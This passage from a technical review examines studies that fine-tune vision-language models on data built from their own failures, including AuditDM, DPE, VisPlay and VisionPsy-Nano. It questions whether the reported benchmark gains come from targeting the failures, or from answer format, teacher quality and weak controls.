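Four of the six scores rose, and the researchers conclude that the data addressed the failures it targeted. But the biggest gain, on Oxford-Pets, is weak evidence of better recognition. Random guessing between two options would score about 50%, and over thousands of photographs would almost never score as low as 39.6%, so a score that low requires a systematic cause. The collection has 25 breeds of dog and 12 of cat, with about 200 pictures of each breed, so a model that nearly always answered "cat" would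 score about a third. A preference for one option letter could produce a similar result, as could a scoring program that failed to read many of the answers.

LLaVA-1.5 could very probably tell a cat from a dog before this training. If so, most of the 57-point gain came from a change in how it expressed the answer. That change helps anyone who needs multiple-choice answers, but it isn't the repair the experiment was meant to test.

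The results on the other datasets are inconclusive. Fashion-MNIST has ten equally common classes, so a model that always picks the same one scores exactly 10%, about what LLaVA scored before and after fine-tuning. The 31-point rise on iNaturalist is large, but the training examples came from failures on everyday photographs taken by visually impaired people, which are unlikely to teach a model about species. Food and common objects are closer to the subjects of those photographs, yet the scores on Food-101 and CIFAR-10 fell slightly.

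Two further checks would help. One is to count how often the model picks each option before and after training, with the options shuffled. The other is to train on the same number of examples from a different cluster, such as errors in reading text. If those examples also raised the Oxford-Pets score to around 96%, the focus on object recognition had little to do with the gain.

### Other models gain from LLaVA's failures

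The same data also improved models whose failures nobody had examined. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues built two more LLaVA-style models, with Gemma-2B and Qwen2-7B as the language models, and trained each with and without about 125,000 examples derived from the original LLaVA's errors.

| Language model | InfoVQA | OK-VQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, the source of the failures | 26.7 → 33.2 | 57.0 → 61.1 | 70.7 → 73.0 |
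| Gemma-2B | 21.8 → 29.8 | 51.7 → 54.8 | 62.3 → 65.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 26.7 → 27.0 | 59.2 → 60.6 | 77.9 → 80.7 |

The researchers present this as an advantage, since one dataset can serve several models. It also casts doubt on the idea that targeting explains the gains. If targeting the Vicuna model's own errors mattered, that model should have gained the most. It did on OK-VQA, but the Gemma model gained more on InfoVQA, and both other models gained more on ScienceQA.

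One explanation for this is that the three models, which learned from the same general image data, may well share many weaknesses, as the Qwen models in the search studies did. Another is that the new examples may be good training data for these benchmarks for any model. To test this, researchers could build a separate training set from each model's failures and train every model on every set. If targeting helps, a model should gain more from the set built from its own failures than from the others.

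The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much stronger finished model, on the synthetic data alone. Its InfoVQA score barely changed, from 82.6 to 82.5, while OK-VQA rose from 42.4 to 53.0 and ScienceQA from 67.9 to 85.5. The starting scores look odd because this model is far ahead of LLaVA on infographics, yet it began almost 15 points behind LLaVA on OK-VQA and three points behind on ScienceQA.

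Yao and colleagues had tested its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 85.5% on a sample of ScienceQA questions before any fine-tuning, using a prompt that asked for the final answer in a fixed form. The two test sets may differ, so the match with the newer model's final score is partly coincidence. Still, fine-tuning brought the newer model up to its predecessor's level, so much of the gain probably came from answer format.

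### AuditDM: searching by disagreement

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues could find failures only on existing questions. Liu and colleagues removed that limit with AuditDM. Their work appeared in December 2025 and then at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, an open VLM from Google, as an auditor that produces questions and images on which the target model disagrees with a group of reference models.

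Given an image, the auditor can write a question about it, a slightly altered description from which an image generator makes a new picture, or a command for an image editor. In one case, the command was to replace a snowboarder's boots, and the question was what the person had on the left hand. Before the edit, both the 3-billion and 28-billion-parameter versions of PaliGemma2 answered "glove". Afterwards, the smaller model still answered "glove", but the larger one answered "nothing", although the edit had not involved the hand.

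For a question Q and an image I, the auditor's reward is:

s(Q, I) = D(target's answer, reference answer)

D is 1 if a judge model finds that the answers differ in meaning and 0 if they agree. GRPO then makes the auditor more likely to write the kind of question or instruction that caused disagreement.

The auditor, unlike the questioner of Jain and colleagues, gets no reward for variety, so it is vulnerable to template collapse. Liu and colleagues instead addressed variety when building their largest training set, by pooling the output of auditors saved at several stages of training and removing duplicates. The failures they show include misread clocks, wrong size comparisons and misunderstood signs.

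The new questions have no recorded answers, so when the researchers audit a single model, the consensus of the reference models stands in for the truth. The reference group comes from the PaliGemma2, Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL families and excludes the target itself. Trusting its consensus depends on two assumptions:

- If the reference models agree on an answer, the question probably makes sense and the image probably contains what is needed to answer it.
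- The target is rarely right when all the reference models are wrong.

The second assumption is weaker than it would be with unrelated models. Google developed both Gemma3 and PaliGemma2, and models with similar training can make the same mistake. If every model in the group reports an object that isn't there, a correct answer from the target model is marked as a failure, and fine-tuning then trains the target to make the same error.

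The hand check of 1,000 disagreements found that 81.3% were real failures and 11.5% were ambiguous questions on which both answers were acceptable. The remaining 7.2% were unanswerable, though Liu and colleagues later described them as either unanswerable or failures shared by all the models. They conclude that 92.8% of the cases carry correct labels. Their breakdown has no separate category for cases in which only the target was right, so it does not directly measure how often the second assumption fails.

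Liu and colleagues started from 20,000 image-question pairs in VQAv2, a large collection of questions about photographs, and had the trained auditor make one new pair from each to test PaliGemma2-3B. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers, and people resolved the cases where the two differed. PaliGemma2-3B failed on 91.1% of the trained auditor's pairs, compared with 21.4% of pairs from an untrained auditor instructed to write questions difficult for vision-language models.

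The search test counted 91.1% of all attempts as failures, which is hard to reconcile with the hand check, where only 81.3% of disagreements were real failures. The two checks may have used different targets or mixes of questions, but more likely the search test counted any departure from the recorded answer as an error, including acceptable answers to ambiguous questions. Real failures and ambiguous cases together made up 92.8% of the hand-checked sample. Correcting for this would lower the 91.1% somewhat, but the untrained auditor was scored the same way, so the conclusion that training made the search far more productive would still hold.

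### Training on the auditor's examples

Liu and colleagues used the auditor's output in two kinds of training run, which provide different evidence about transfer. In the first, they fine-tuned PaliGemma2-3B separately for each of eight tasks. They trained the baseline on the task's own training set and the comparison model on that set plus auditor-made examples, which numbered about one per original example before filtering.

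| Task | Original training set | With auditor's examples | PaliGemma2-28B, original set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (photographs) | 84.8 | 86.7 | 85.8 |
| GQA (photographs) | 68.1 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 64.1 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 76.0 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 73.6 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 54.0 | 63.8 | 61.3 |
| RefCOCO (locating objects) | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
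| COCO captions | 143.4 | 145.1 | 145.2 |

All eight scores rose, and on six tasks the small model overtook one nine times its size. Its lead over the larger model on ChartQA is less impressive because the 10-billion-parameter version scored 66.4, higher than either model.

In these runs the auditor worked from images in each task's training set, and the researchers then tested the model on that same task, so the results are evidence of improvement on new questions from a familiar source, not of transfer to a new one. The baseline also had about half as many training examples. The three largest gains were on ChartQA, AI2D and OK-VQA, which have small training sets, and extra data of almost any relevant kind tends to help most when there is little to begin with. OK-VQA has 9,009 training questions, compared with more than 400,000 for VQAv2, where the gain was 1.9 points.

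For the second, broader kind of test run, the researchers collected 1.3 million images, a little over half from a web-scale collection and the rest from academic datasets. They used the auditor to generate training samples without human labels, fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on the samples, trained new auditors against the improved model and repeated the process once. They evaluated the result on eight general benchmarks. The middle column below comes from a control in their appendix.

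| Benchmark | Gemma3-4B | Trained on the same images without AuditDM | Trained with AuditDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 67.6 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| MMTBench | 53.2 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| SEED-Bench (images) | 65.7 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| MMMU | 39.6 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| MMStar | 46.1 | 45.6 | 52.4 |
| RealWorldQA | 54.5 | 56.3 | 61.4 |
| POPE | 85.1 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| MME (points) | 1376.0 | 1321.6 | 1450.3 |

Liu and colleagues give the final MMBench score as 73.8 in their introduction, but their results table lists that as the score of the larger Gemma3-12B. Whether the final score is taken from the introduction or the table, these gains are much larger than those LLaVA made outside its source benchmarks, and the auditor was not working from the benchmarks' own training sets. However, the filters that the researchers describe check images for quality and variety, not for overlap with the test images.

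The dataset was also far larger. Liu and colleagues report 6.5 million samples, with five questions per image. Training on a fifth of the data raised the average over the seven benchmarks scored in per cent from 58.8 to 62.5, and training on all of it raised the average to 64.5, so a fifth of the data produced about two-thirds of the full gain.

Answer parsing may also have contributed to the gains. The researchers rewrote the script that extracts final answers from responses and used it for every model. That is fair, but a trained model could still have benefited if training made its answers more regular and so easier to parse. In Qi and Wang's experiment, an MMBench gain of 6.5 points disappeared when a language model extracted the answers. AuditDM's largest gains, of 5.6 to 7.4 points, were on benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, while its gain on POPE, which uses yes/no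 questions, was only 0.4 points.

This is only a hint, because POPE may have left little room to improve (even Gemma3-27B scores just 85.2) and scores did rise on MME, which also uses yes/no questions. Counting unreadable answers before and after training would settle the question.

### Components that lowered scores

More auditor-made data did not always help. Liu and colleagues tested the auditor's three kinds of output separately on a lower-resolution version of PaliGemma2-3B. In the table, "fell" means that performance dropped as they added more data of that kind.

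| Added data | GQA | RefCOCO | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| New questions | 68.5 | fell | 78.2 |
| Newly generated images | 66.9 | fell | fell |
| Edited images | 67.2 | 74.6 | 76.3 |
| Best combination | 69.8 | 74.6 | 79.4 |

RefCOCO requires the model to locate an object precisely, and the reference models could not provide accurate positions for new questions or new pictures. Edited images helped because the researchers allowed only edits that left the object where it was. On AI2D, the problem was probably the image generator, which draws diagrams badly.

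New questions brought larger gains on GQA and AI2D than any of the changes to images. They also take the least compute to make, since they need no image generator. For the Gemma3-4B experiment, Liu and colleagues report 29 hours on 16 high-end GPUs to train the auditor and another 63 hours to generate the images. The search for failures is worth that compute only if the resulting data works better than data made without it.

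### Targeting or a better teacher

To measure the effect of targeting, researchers would need to compare the targeted data with the same amount of data that the same teachers produced without regard to the target model's failures. For OK-VQA, GPT-4o could start from 607 randomly chosen training questions, write 9,009 new examples and apply the same filter. If a model trained on those examples also reached about 61%, then selecting questions that LLaVA had failed would have made no difference.

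Ben Melech Stan and colleagues report no such run, in either the main text or the appendix. The closest they come is a comparison with other synthetic datasets. At about 125,000 examples each, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Added data | InfoVQA | OK-VQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 57.0 | 70.7 |
| ALLaVA | 28.8 | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| CoSyn | 29.6 | 57.7 | 70.9 |
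| Failure-based | 33.2 | 61.1 | 73.0 |

ALLaVA consists of real images with questions and answers written by GPT-4V, and CoSyn contains text-rich images rendered from code. The failure-based data is clearly better on these three benchmarks, and it also beat two smaller datasets at matched sizes. But it started from the training questions of the benchmarks in the table, so it had their topics and answer formats, which the rival datasets did not. ALLaVA's large drop on OK-VQA, even with a teacher as capable as GPT-4V, shows how much the result can depend on how well the added data fits the test.

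The training data still improved LLaVA when Qwen2-VL-7B replaced GPT-4o as the teacher that wrote it. The gains were 7.0% on InfoVQA and 3.5% on OK-VQA, compared with 2.7% and 10% with GPT-4o. The InfoVQA figure for Qwen2-VL should be treated with some caution because it differs between the two versions of the study. The result suggests that the method does not depend on a leading commercial model. It does not rule out the teacher's influence, because Qwen2-VL-7B is much stronger than LLaVA despite its similar size. On MMBench, Yao and colleagues measured 82.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 64.3% for LLaVA.

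AuditDM has a partial control, the run on the same images. Averaged over the seven benchmarks scored in per cent, that run gained 0.9 points and AuditDM gained 5.6, so exposure to the images explains little of the improvement. For images without existing questions, Liu and colleagues used an untrained Gemma3-4B to write them, but they do not specify which model supplied the answers. If it was Gemma3-4B, the target model learned from its own answers in the control and from the reference models' consensus in the main run. The control would then have lacked both the targeting and the reference models' answers.

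In a complete control, the untrained auditor would write the questions and make the new images, and the reference models would answer the questions, for the same number of samples. Liu and colleagues could have run this control, since they report using the untrained auditor as one source of their training data.

The earliest of the three studies, by Yao and colleagues, has the best control for this purpose. They drew their targeted examples from Vision-Flan, a collection of existing, human-labelled datasets, so a gain cannot come from copying answers that the teacher wrote. They compared these examples with equal numbers of random ones, and also with examples chosen for similarity to the task's questions, whether or not LLaVA had failed those questions. The averages below cover all seven tests, on which LLaVA averaged 63.6 before fine-tuning.

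| Examples used | Random | Similar to the task's questions | Matched to missing skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 67.1 | 69.4 | 71.6 |
| 30,000 | 69.8 | 71.2 | 73.1 |
| 100,000 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 73.8 |

Targeting helped at every training-set size, but its advantage over random selection shrank from 4.5 points with 10,000 examples to 2.0 with 100,000. Random examples produced 44% of the gain from targeted ones at the smaller size and 80% at the larger. About half of the advantage at 10,000 examples came from choosing examples that resembled the task, without diagnosing errors. Targeting is therefore most useful when training data or computing time is scarce. Training on all 1.55 million examples gave an average score of 73.3, slightly lower than training on the 100,000 targeted ones.

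The diagnosis did not need to be very accurate. On 100 hand-labelled ScienceQA errors, the researchers' method found the faulty reasoning step 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a random choice. Yet using random steps instead to select 10,000 examples lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on classifying furniture and 3.5 points on matching images with captions. There was also little sign of broader transfer. The score on MMBench, the one general benchmark among the seven tests, moved from 64.3 to 64.4.

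Other recent comparisons disagree about how much it matters to target a model's failures. *RePair* (2026) studies models that match pictures with captions. With 20,000 to 100,000 synthetic examples, training on data built from retrieval failures gave better results than every alternative on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, and the lead widened as the number of examples grew. The alternatives were other published methods that create examples differently, so some of the lead may come from better examples rather than from targeting failures.

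Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, controlled more tightly for this and found no benefit. Their models outline camouflaged animals and do not process language. They sorted unlabelled photographs into 75 clusters, picked the clusters on which the model was least certain, and chose 1,000 synthetic images resembling them. Over eight training runs per condition, training on these images scored 0.0024 higher than training on randomly selected ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is well below the 0.0069 they required to count the effect as real. Replacing the uncertainty scores with the model's true errors on each cluster didn't help either. The experiment could detect larger effects, such as the 0.0197 gap to a baseline they expected to be worse, but not very small ones.

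Dobhal and Singh also identify a problem with random baselines. Targeted data is concentrated on a few kinds of image, while random data is spread out, so the two differ in concentration as well as in what they target. They therefore shuffled the uncertainty scores among the clusters, which kept the data just as concentrated but on arbitrary clusters. The shuffled and targeted selections were about equally easy for a classifier to distinguish from random data.

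The null result may not apply to VLMs, because they can learn a fact or an answer format from a new example as well as a visual pattern. But the problem with the baseline applies to the OK-VQA experiment, in which the synthetic examples came from 607 questions and the real ones from 9,009. A control would need 607 other questions that LLaVA had answered correctly and that covered as few topics as the failures.

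## Repeated loops of diagnosis and training

A model's failures change as it trains, so examples built around its first errors gradually stop matching its weaknesses. Some researchers therefore retest the model after training and build the next batch of data from the new results. Liu and colleagues did this for one extra round with AuditDM. Jia and colleagues based their method, Diagnostic-driven Progressive Evolution (DPE), released in February 2026, on this retesting. They also ran DPE without the diagnosis, which helps separate the effect of targeting from the effect of the stronger models that write the data.

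### From test answers to data quotas

The 200 diagnostic questions in each round are a random sample from Vision-SR1-47K, a collection of about 47,000 images with questions and answers. Qwen-VL-Max, a larger commercial model, checks the reasoning and final answers and computes the accuracy in each of the 12 categories, which include formulas, maps, medical images and artworks. It then writes instructions for the next batch of data based on recurring errors, such as ignoring the units on a chart's axis. It can request longer reasoning or stricter answer formats.

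Each category's accuracy determines how many new examples it gets. The category's weight depends on which range its accuracy falls in. Its share is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and its quota is the share times the batch size, rounded down. Suppose there are four categories and 1,000 examples to make, and the weight is 3 for an accuracy below 50%, 2 for 50% to 75%, and 1 above that.

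| Category | Correct answers | Weight | Share | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 8 of 17 (47%) | 3 | 3/7 | 428 |
| Formulas | 10 of 17 (59%) | 2 | 2/7 | 285 |
| Everyday objects | 14 of 17 (82%) | 1 | 1/7 | 142 |
| Natural scenes | 15 of 17 (88%) | 1 | 1/7 | 142 |

If the model had answered one more chart question correctly, its accuracy on charts would have been 53%, which would have lowered the weight to 2 and the quota to 333. The example uses 17 questions per category because that is roughly 200 questions divided among 12 categories. With 17 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points, so the quotas partly reflect chance. A new sample of questions in the next round can correct a bad quota, but only after the model has trained on the data produced to fill it.

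### Writing and filtering the examples

Four AI agents, each with a separate job, fill the quotas. Jia and colleagues ran them on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Max.

- The planner specifies each example: its category, what the image must contain, the form of the question and the weakness to target.
- The image selector searches the web for something like "bar chart with legend", discards unreadable results and, where necessary, crops, combines or edits pictures.
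- The question generator writes a question and a reference answer.
- The validator checks that the example fits its category, that the image contains enough to answer the question, that the answer is verifiable and that the format is right. An example that fails any of these checks goes back for another attempt.

The system produced about 4,000 training examples from 1,000 seed examples. A filter then kept the questions of medium difficulty, and the target model trained on them with GRPO.

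The filter suits GRPO because a group of answers that all get the same reward provides no learning signal. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a reward of 1 or 0 has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Eight answers all get the same reward less than 1% of the time when p is 0.5, and about 43% of the time when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

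The bound p(1 − p)/2β², which Jia and colleagues also cite for the filter, is an approximation that works when the drift penalty β is large. With β = 0.01 and a pass rate p of 0.5, it gives 1,250, while the exact distance between the starting model and the best one is about 49. At that β, the exact distance is greatest for questions the model passes only about 1% of the time. The practical case for using questions of middling difficulty therefore depends on the contrast between passing and failing answers within each group.

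The filter also partly counteracts the diagnosis. Categories on which the model does badly get large quotas, but before training the filter removes the questions the model always gets wrong. It keeps two-option questions on which the model only guesses, because a guess is right half the time.

### Three rounds on an older model

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B for three rounds and tested them on 11 benchmarks. They used the older model to compare DPE with VisPlay, a method in which a model learns from its own questions and answers.

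| Benchmark | Untrained | VisPlay, round 3 | DPE, round 1 | DPE, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college subjects) | 53.1 | 54.9 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| RealWorldQA (photographs) | 68.6 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 70.5 |
| MMVet (mixed skills) | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| MMStar (mixed skills) | 63.3 | 65.1 | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 43.1 | 44.2 | 43.8 | 45.1 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 25.9 | 25.7 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
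| MathVista (mathematics) | 65.5 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| CharXiv (chart reasoning) | 36.8 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 40.9 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| HallusionBench (hallucination) | 65.0 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 69.0 |
| BLINK (multiple images) | 56.0 | 55.7 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Average | 57.3 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 59.3 |

All 11 scores were higher after three rounds of DPE than before training, though BLINK rose by only 0.2 points and MathVision by 0.6. More than half of the average gain came in the first round. The later gains might also have come from more data based on the first diagnosis, so the value of repeating the diagnosis is unclear. A run with one diagnosis and the same total amount of data would show whether repeating it helps.

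DPE scored higher than *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) on every benchmark, but the comparison is weak evidence about the value of diagnosis because the two methods get their answers from different sources. *VisPlay* starts with two copies of one VLM. The first writes questions about unlabelled images, and the second answers each question several times. The questioner's reward is 1 − |2c − 1|, where c is the share of the most common answer, minus a penalty for repetitive questions, so the reward is highest when half the answers agree. The most common answer then serves as the label for training the second copy.

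A majority vote is least reliable on these questions. As the questioner improved, the estimated accuracy of the labels fell from 72% in the first round to 65% and then 61%. DPE took its answers from some of the strongest commercial models of 2025, which could have given it the same one-point lead even with random quotas.

Jia and colleagues also compared DPE with training on the 47,000 existing examples. DPE used about 3,000 examples and scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher on the four benchmarks they report. New examples from strong models can therefore replace a much larger fixed collection, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of which examples were chosen from the effect of their quality either.

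### Removing the diagnosis

The run without diagnosis is a better test of targeting because the other settings stayed the same. Jia and colleagues report its results on two benchmarks, along with a run in which the image selector could not search for or edit images.

| Version, after three rounds | CharXiv | MathVision |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 36.8 | 25.89 |
| Full DPE | 40.91 | 26.51 |
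| Without diagnosis | 36.7 | 25.99 |
| Without image search and editing | 38.1 | 26.18 |

They conclude that diagnosis is crucial for steady improvement. On MathVision, however, the full version scored only 0.5 points higher than the version without diagnosis. The scores are consistent with 806 and 790 correct answers out of 3,040. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 1.1 points. Both versions answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, but the gap would be statistically significant only if there were no more than about 64 questions, or 2% of the test, that just one version answered correctly.

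The CharXiv gap is 4.2 points. All the other CharXiv scores are multiples of 0.1, which fits a test of 1,000 questions. If the test has that many, the standard error of the gap is at most about 2.2 points, and probably less because both scores come from the same questions, so the gap exceeds sampling error.

The main evidence for diagnosis depends on a CharXiv score of 40.91, which may be wrong. It isn't a multiple of 0.1, and it doesn't fit the published average. The final model's 11 scores average 59.5, not 59.3, while the other averages in the table match their scores almost exactly. A CharXiv score of 38.5 would resolve both discrepancies, but it would also cut the gap to 1.8 points, which is within sampling error. Jia and colleagues use 40.91 throughout their text, so the mistake may be in the average instead.

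Sampling error also doesn't include the variation between training runs. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which describes a similar diagnosis-guided loop for text-only models, gives means and standard deviations over three runs, while Jia and colleagues give one score per version. They also link the quotas to particular gains, noting that CharXiv scores rose after extra chart data in the first round and MathVision scores rose after extra formula data in the second. Those gains amount to nine questions on CharXiv and four on MathVision.

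### The ten-point jump on MMStar

The newer model seems to have improved more, from an average of 65.6 to 68.0 over three rounds. Much of the gain came from MMStar, where its score rose from 61.3 to 71.4 in a single round. Without MMStar, the average gain would have been 1.5 points instead of 2.4.

A ten-point rise after training on a few thousand examples is surprising, but the developer's figures suggest an explanation. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on ten of the 11 benchmarks for the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, without this additional training.

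| Benchmark | Untrained, in the DPE study | DPE, round 1 | DPE, round 3 | Untrained, published by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 65.4 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| RealWorldQA | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| MMVet | 67.3 | 70.9 | 72.8 | not listed |
| MMStar | 61.3 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 70.9 |
| MathVerse | 53.2 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| MathVision | 52.0 | 52.0 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| MathVista | 76.2 | 76.6 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
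| CharXiv | 47.2 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 46.4 |
| ChartQA | 85.1 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| HallusionBench | 74.2 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 61.1 |
| BLINK | 68.5 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 69.1 |

The model could evidently score about as well without DPE training. In Qwen's tests, the untrained model scored 70.9 on MMStar, half a point below its score after one round of DPE, and 69.6 on MMMU, slightly above its score after all three rounds in the DPE study.

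The pattern extends to other tests. On nine benchmarks that both groups report, Jia and colleagues measured an average of 64.5 before DPE and 66.8 after it, while Qwen's own test of the model without DPE gave 67.8. These averages exclude HallusionBench, for which the two groups probably used different measures. Scores on RealWorldQA, ChartQA and HallusionBench fell slightly over the three rounds, and the MathVista score ended where it began. Jia and colleagues still list 76.2 on MathVista among the new best results they credit to DPE.

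Scores for one unchanged model can differ by 17 points depending on the prompt, the permitted answer length and the program that extracts the final choice, so the low starting scores don't mean that Jia and colleagues tested the model carelessly. For the same untrained model, *M2Note* (2026) reports 62.1 on MMStar and 67.1 on MMMU, while Heakl and colleagues report 65.0 and 50.1.

Answer extraction alone can have a larger effect than that. *Learning to Look* (2026) describes a model that scored 8.9% on MMMU because the standard program could not find the final choice in its long answers. Better extraction rules raised the score on the same saved answers to 55.1%. The researchers were using VLMEvalKit, one of the two testing programs in the DPE study. Qi and Wang's apparent gain on MMBench likewise disappeared with a different parser.

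DPE could easily teach a model to give more readable answers. GRPO rewards answers that match a reference, and both the diagnosis and the validator deal explicitly with format. A model that learned to finish its reasoning sooner and state its choice clearly would gain most on multiple-choice tests. Some of the MMStar gain may still come from better reasoning, and rescoring the saved answers with a language model would show how much.

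### VisPlay's gains in other hands

VisPlay's results suggest the same explanation. He and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 23.1 on MMMU before further training. They describe MMMU as a set of four-choice questions, so guessing would score about 25. After three rounds of training the model reached 38.3, still well below the 53.1 that Jia and colleagues measured before any further training.

He and colleagues report an average gain of 8.2 points for this model over seven benchmarks. When Jia and colleagues ran VisPlay on the same model, the average over their 11 benchmarks rose by 1.0 point. Heakl and colleagues list changes of +0.26, −0.23 and +0.21 points for VisPlay on three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Their scores for the smallest model match those in *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026) wherever the two tables overlap, so both probably use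 the same measurements. The benchmarks and models differ between studies, but the large gains have appeared only where the starting scores were unusually low.

He and colleagues also trained each model on questions from an untrained questioner, which shows how much the adaptive search adds. Several of their published averages do not match the scores listed beside them. Recomputed from those scores, the 7B model's average is 40.4 before training, 46.1 with the untrained questioner and 49.9 after three rounds of VisPlay. About 60% of the gain therefore came without searching for hard questions. For a third model, MiMo-VL-7B, the published average rises from 43.6 to 45.7, but the recomputed one falls from 52.4 to 51.3.

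Better labels seem to help more than repetition. Heakl and colleagues used a program to compute the answers to generated questions, and their 2B model's average score rose by 3.18 points after one round and 3.84 after three. But one of their largest gains started from a low score. Their 8B model rose from 50.1 to 57.6 on MMMU, which is still 12 points below the score Qwen published for the same model without this training.

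### A running catalogue of weaknesses

*VisionPsy-Nano* describes a model with 460 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Its developers first trained it on about six million general examples, then added material on documents, charts, spatial questions and following instructions. They searched for the remaining failures only after this training.

In each round of the search, the teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, receives 21 images and writes up to four questions about each. Most of the images come from sources on which the small model has been failing. The teacher grades the small model's answers while looking at the image, then uses the 40 most recent failures to rewrite its catalogue of the model's weaknesses. The loop ran for 300 rounds and produced 17,811 graded answers, of which 78.3% were marked wrong or only partly right. Because the teacher wrote the questions and also graded the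 answers, some of these failures are probably not real.

The catalogue started with 13 entries written by the developers and ended with 37. All 24 additions appeared within the first 51 rounds. Nearly 11,000 further answers added no new type of failure, but they did make the descriptions more specific. For example, an entry about misreading numbers came to include mistakes such as reading "S$6" as "56" and "35%" as "39".

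The small model's weights stayed fixed during these 300 rounds, so the loop repeated only the diagnosis. The training data came from a separate search through labelled examples for questions that had reliable answers and that the model got wrong. The catalogue determined what kinds of data to make from them. For each failure, the teacher wrote an explanation leading to the known answer, a rewording or a harder question. The teacher then had to answer each new item consistently without seeing the proposed answer. The developers also added two million replay examples and public datasets aimed at the same weaknesses.

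They fine-tuned six copies of the model, one for each area of weakness, and merged them using TIES, which keeps only the largest 20% of each copy's weight changes. Where some copies raise a weight and others lower it, TIES picks the direction by weighted majority and averages only the changes in that direction.

| Stage | Average over 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.9 |
| General training | 60.0 |
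| Training on broad skills | 61.3 |
| Training on diagnosed weaknesses, then merging | 62.3 |
| Preference training | 62.3 |

The training stage aimed at the diagnosed weaknesses accounts for 1.0 of the 7.4 points gained. In that stage, scores rose from 44.5 to 49.2 on InfoVQA and from 75.5 to 77.8 on ChartQA, but fell from 61.2 to 59.2 on RealWorldQA and from 32.9 to 31.8 on MMMU.

The developers tested whether targeting helps by fine-tuning other copies on the same amount of random data. They report results for the best copy of each kind, before merging.

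| Training data | Documents and text | Perception | Reasoning | Instructions and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.9 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 65.3 |
| Random | 70.3 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 64.5 |
| Targeted at failures | 72.5 | 61.9 | 51.9 | 65.2 |

The developers point out that the targeted copy is ahead of the random one in all four areas, but only its 2.2-point lead on documents is substantial. The comparison controls for the amount of data but not for its source. The targeted set contained the teacher's explanations and new questions, plus training data from ChartQA and TextVQA, which are both among the documents tests. Part of the lead may therefore come from the teacher or from practice on those datasets. A stricter control would have used random failures given to the same teacher, or successes chosen from the same datasets.

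The evaluation was more careful than in most of these studies. Before training, the developers removed 5,741 images that duplicated or closely resembled test images. On five benchmarks they replaced exact text matching with a language-model judge, because exact matching marks "12 percent" wrong when the key has "12%". The change raised the starting model's scores by 6.7 points on average and the final models' by 5.0. With exact matching, the improvement on those benchmarks would therefore have looked about 1.7 points larger, purely because of answer format. The judge was the same model as the teacher, but scoring with two OpenAI judges gave almost the same lead over a rival small model.

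Retesting also found a failure that earlier training had made worse and the benchmarks had missed. On 395 prompts that called for long answers, the starting model got stuck repeating itself on four and the merged model on 17. The developers then trained the merged model to prefer its own clean answers over its repetitive ones, which cut the number to one. This largely corrected the failure, but the developers used the same rules for detecting repetition to select the training pairs and score the test, so the model may have learned to avoid only the patterns those rules detect.

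### Prompts that succeed about half the time

Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to image generation in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*. They worked with BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that can both interpret and create images. A failure here is an image that does not match its prompt.

The researchers began with visual patterns that VLMs are known to misread and wrote prompts that image generators, even commercial ones, got wrong in roughly half of manual tests. They wrote about 50 prompts in each of five categories: relative position, orientation, written text, number of objects, and structural details such as a missing chair leg. A language model expanded these into about 3,500 prompts, which the researchers call the Multimodal Generative Weaknesses dataset. BAGEL then generated 100 pictures for each prompt, writing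 a plan before each one.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored every picture by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the picture matched the prompt. The researchers trained BAGEL on its own plans and pictures, weighting each by exp(5r), where r is the normalised score, so a picture that scores one unit higher counts about 148 times as much. As with GRPO, the training needs both successes and failures on the same prompt.

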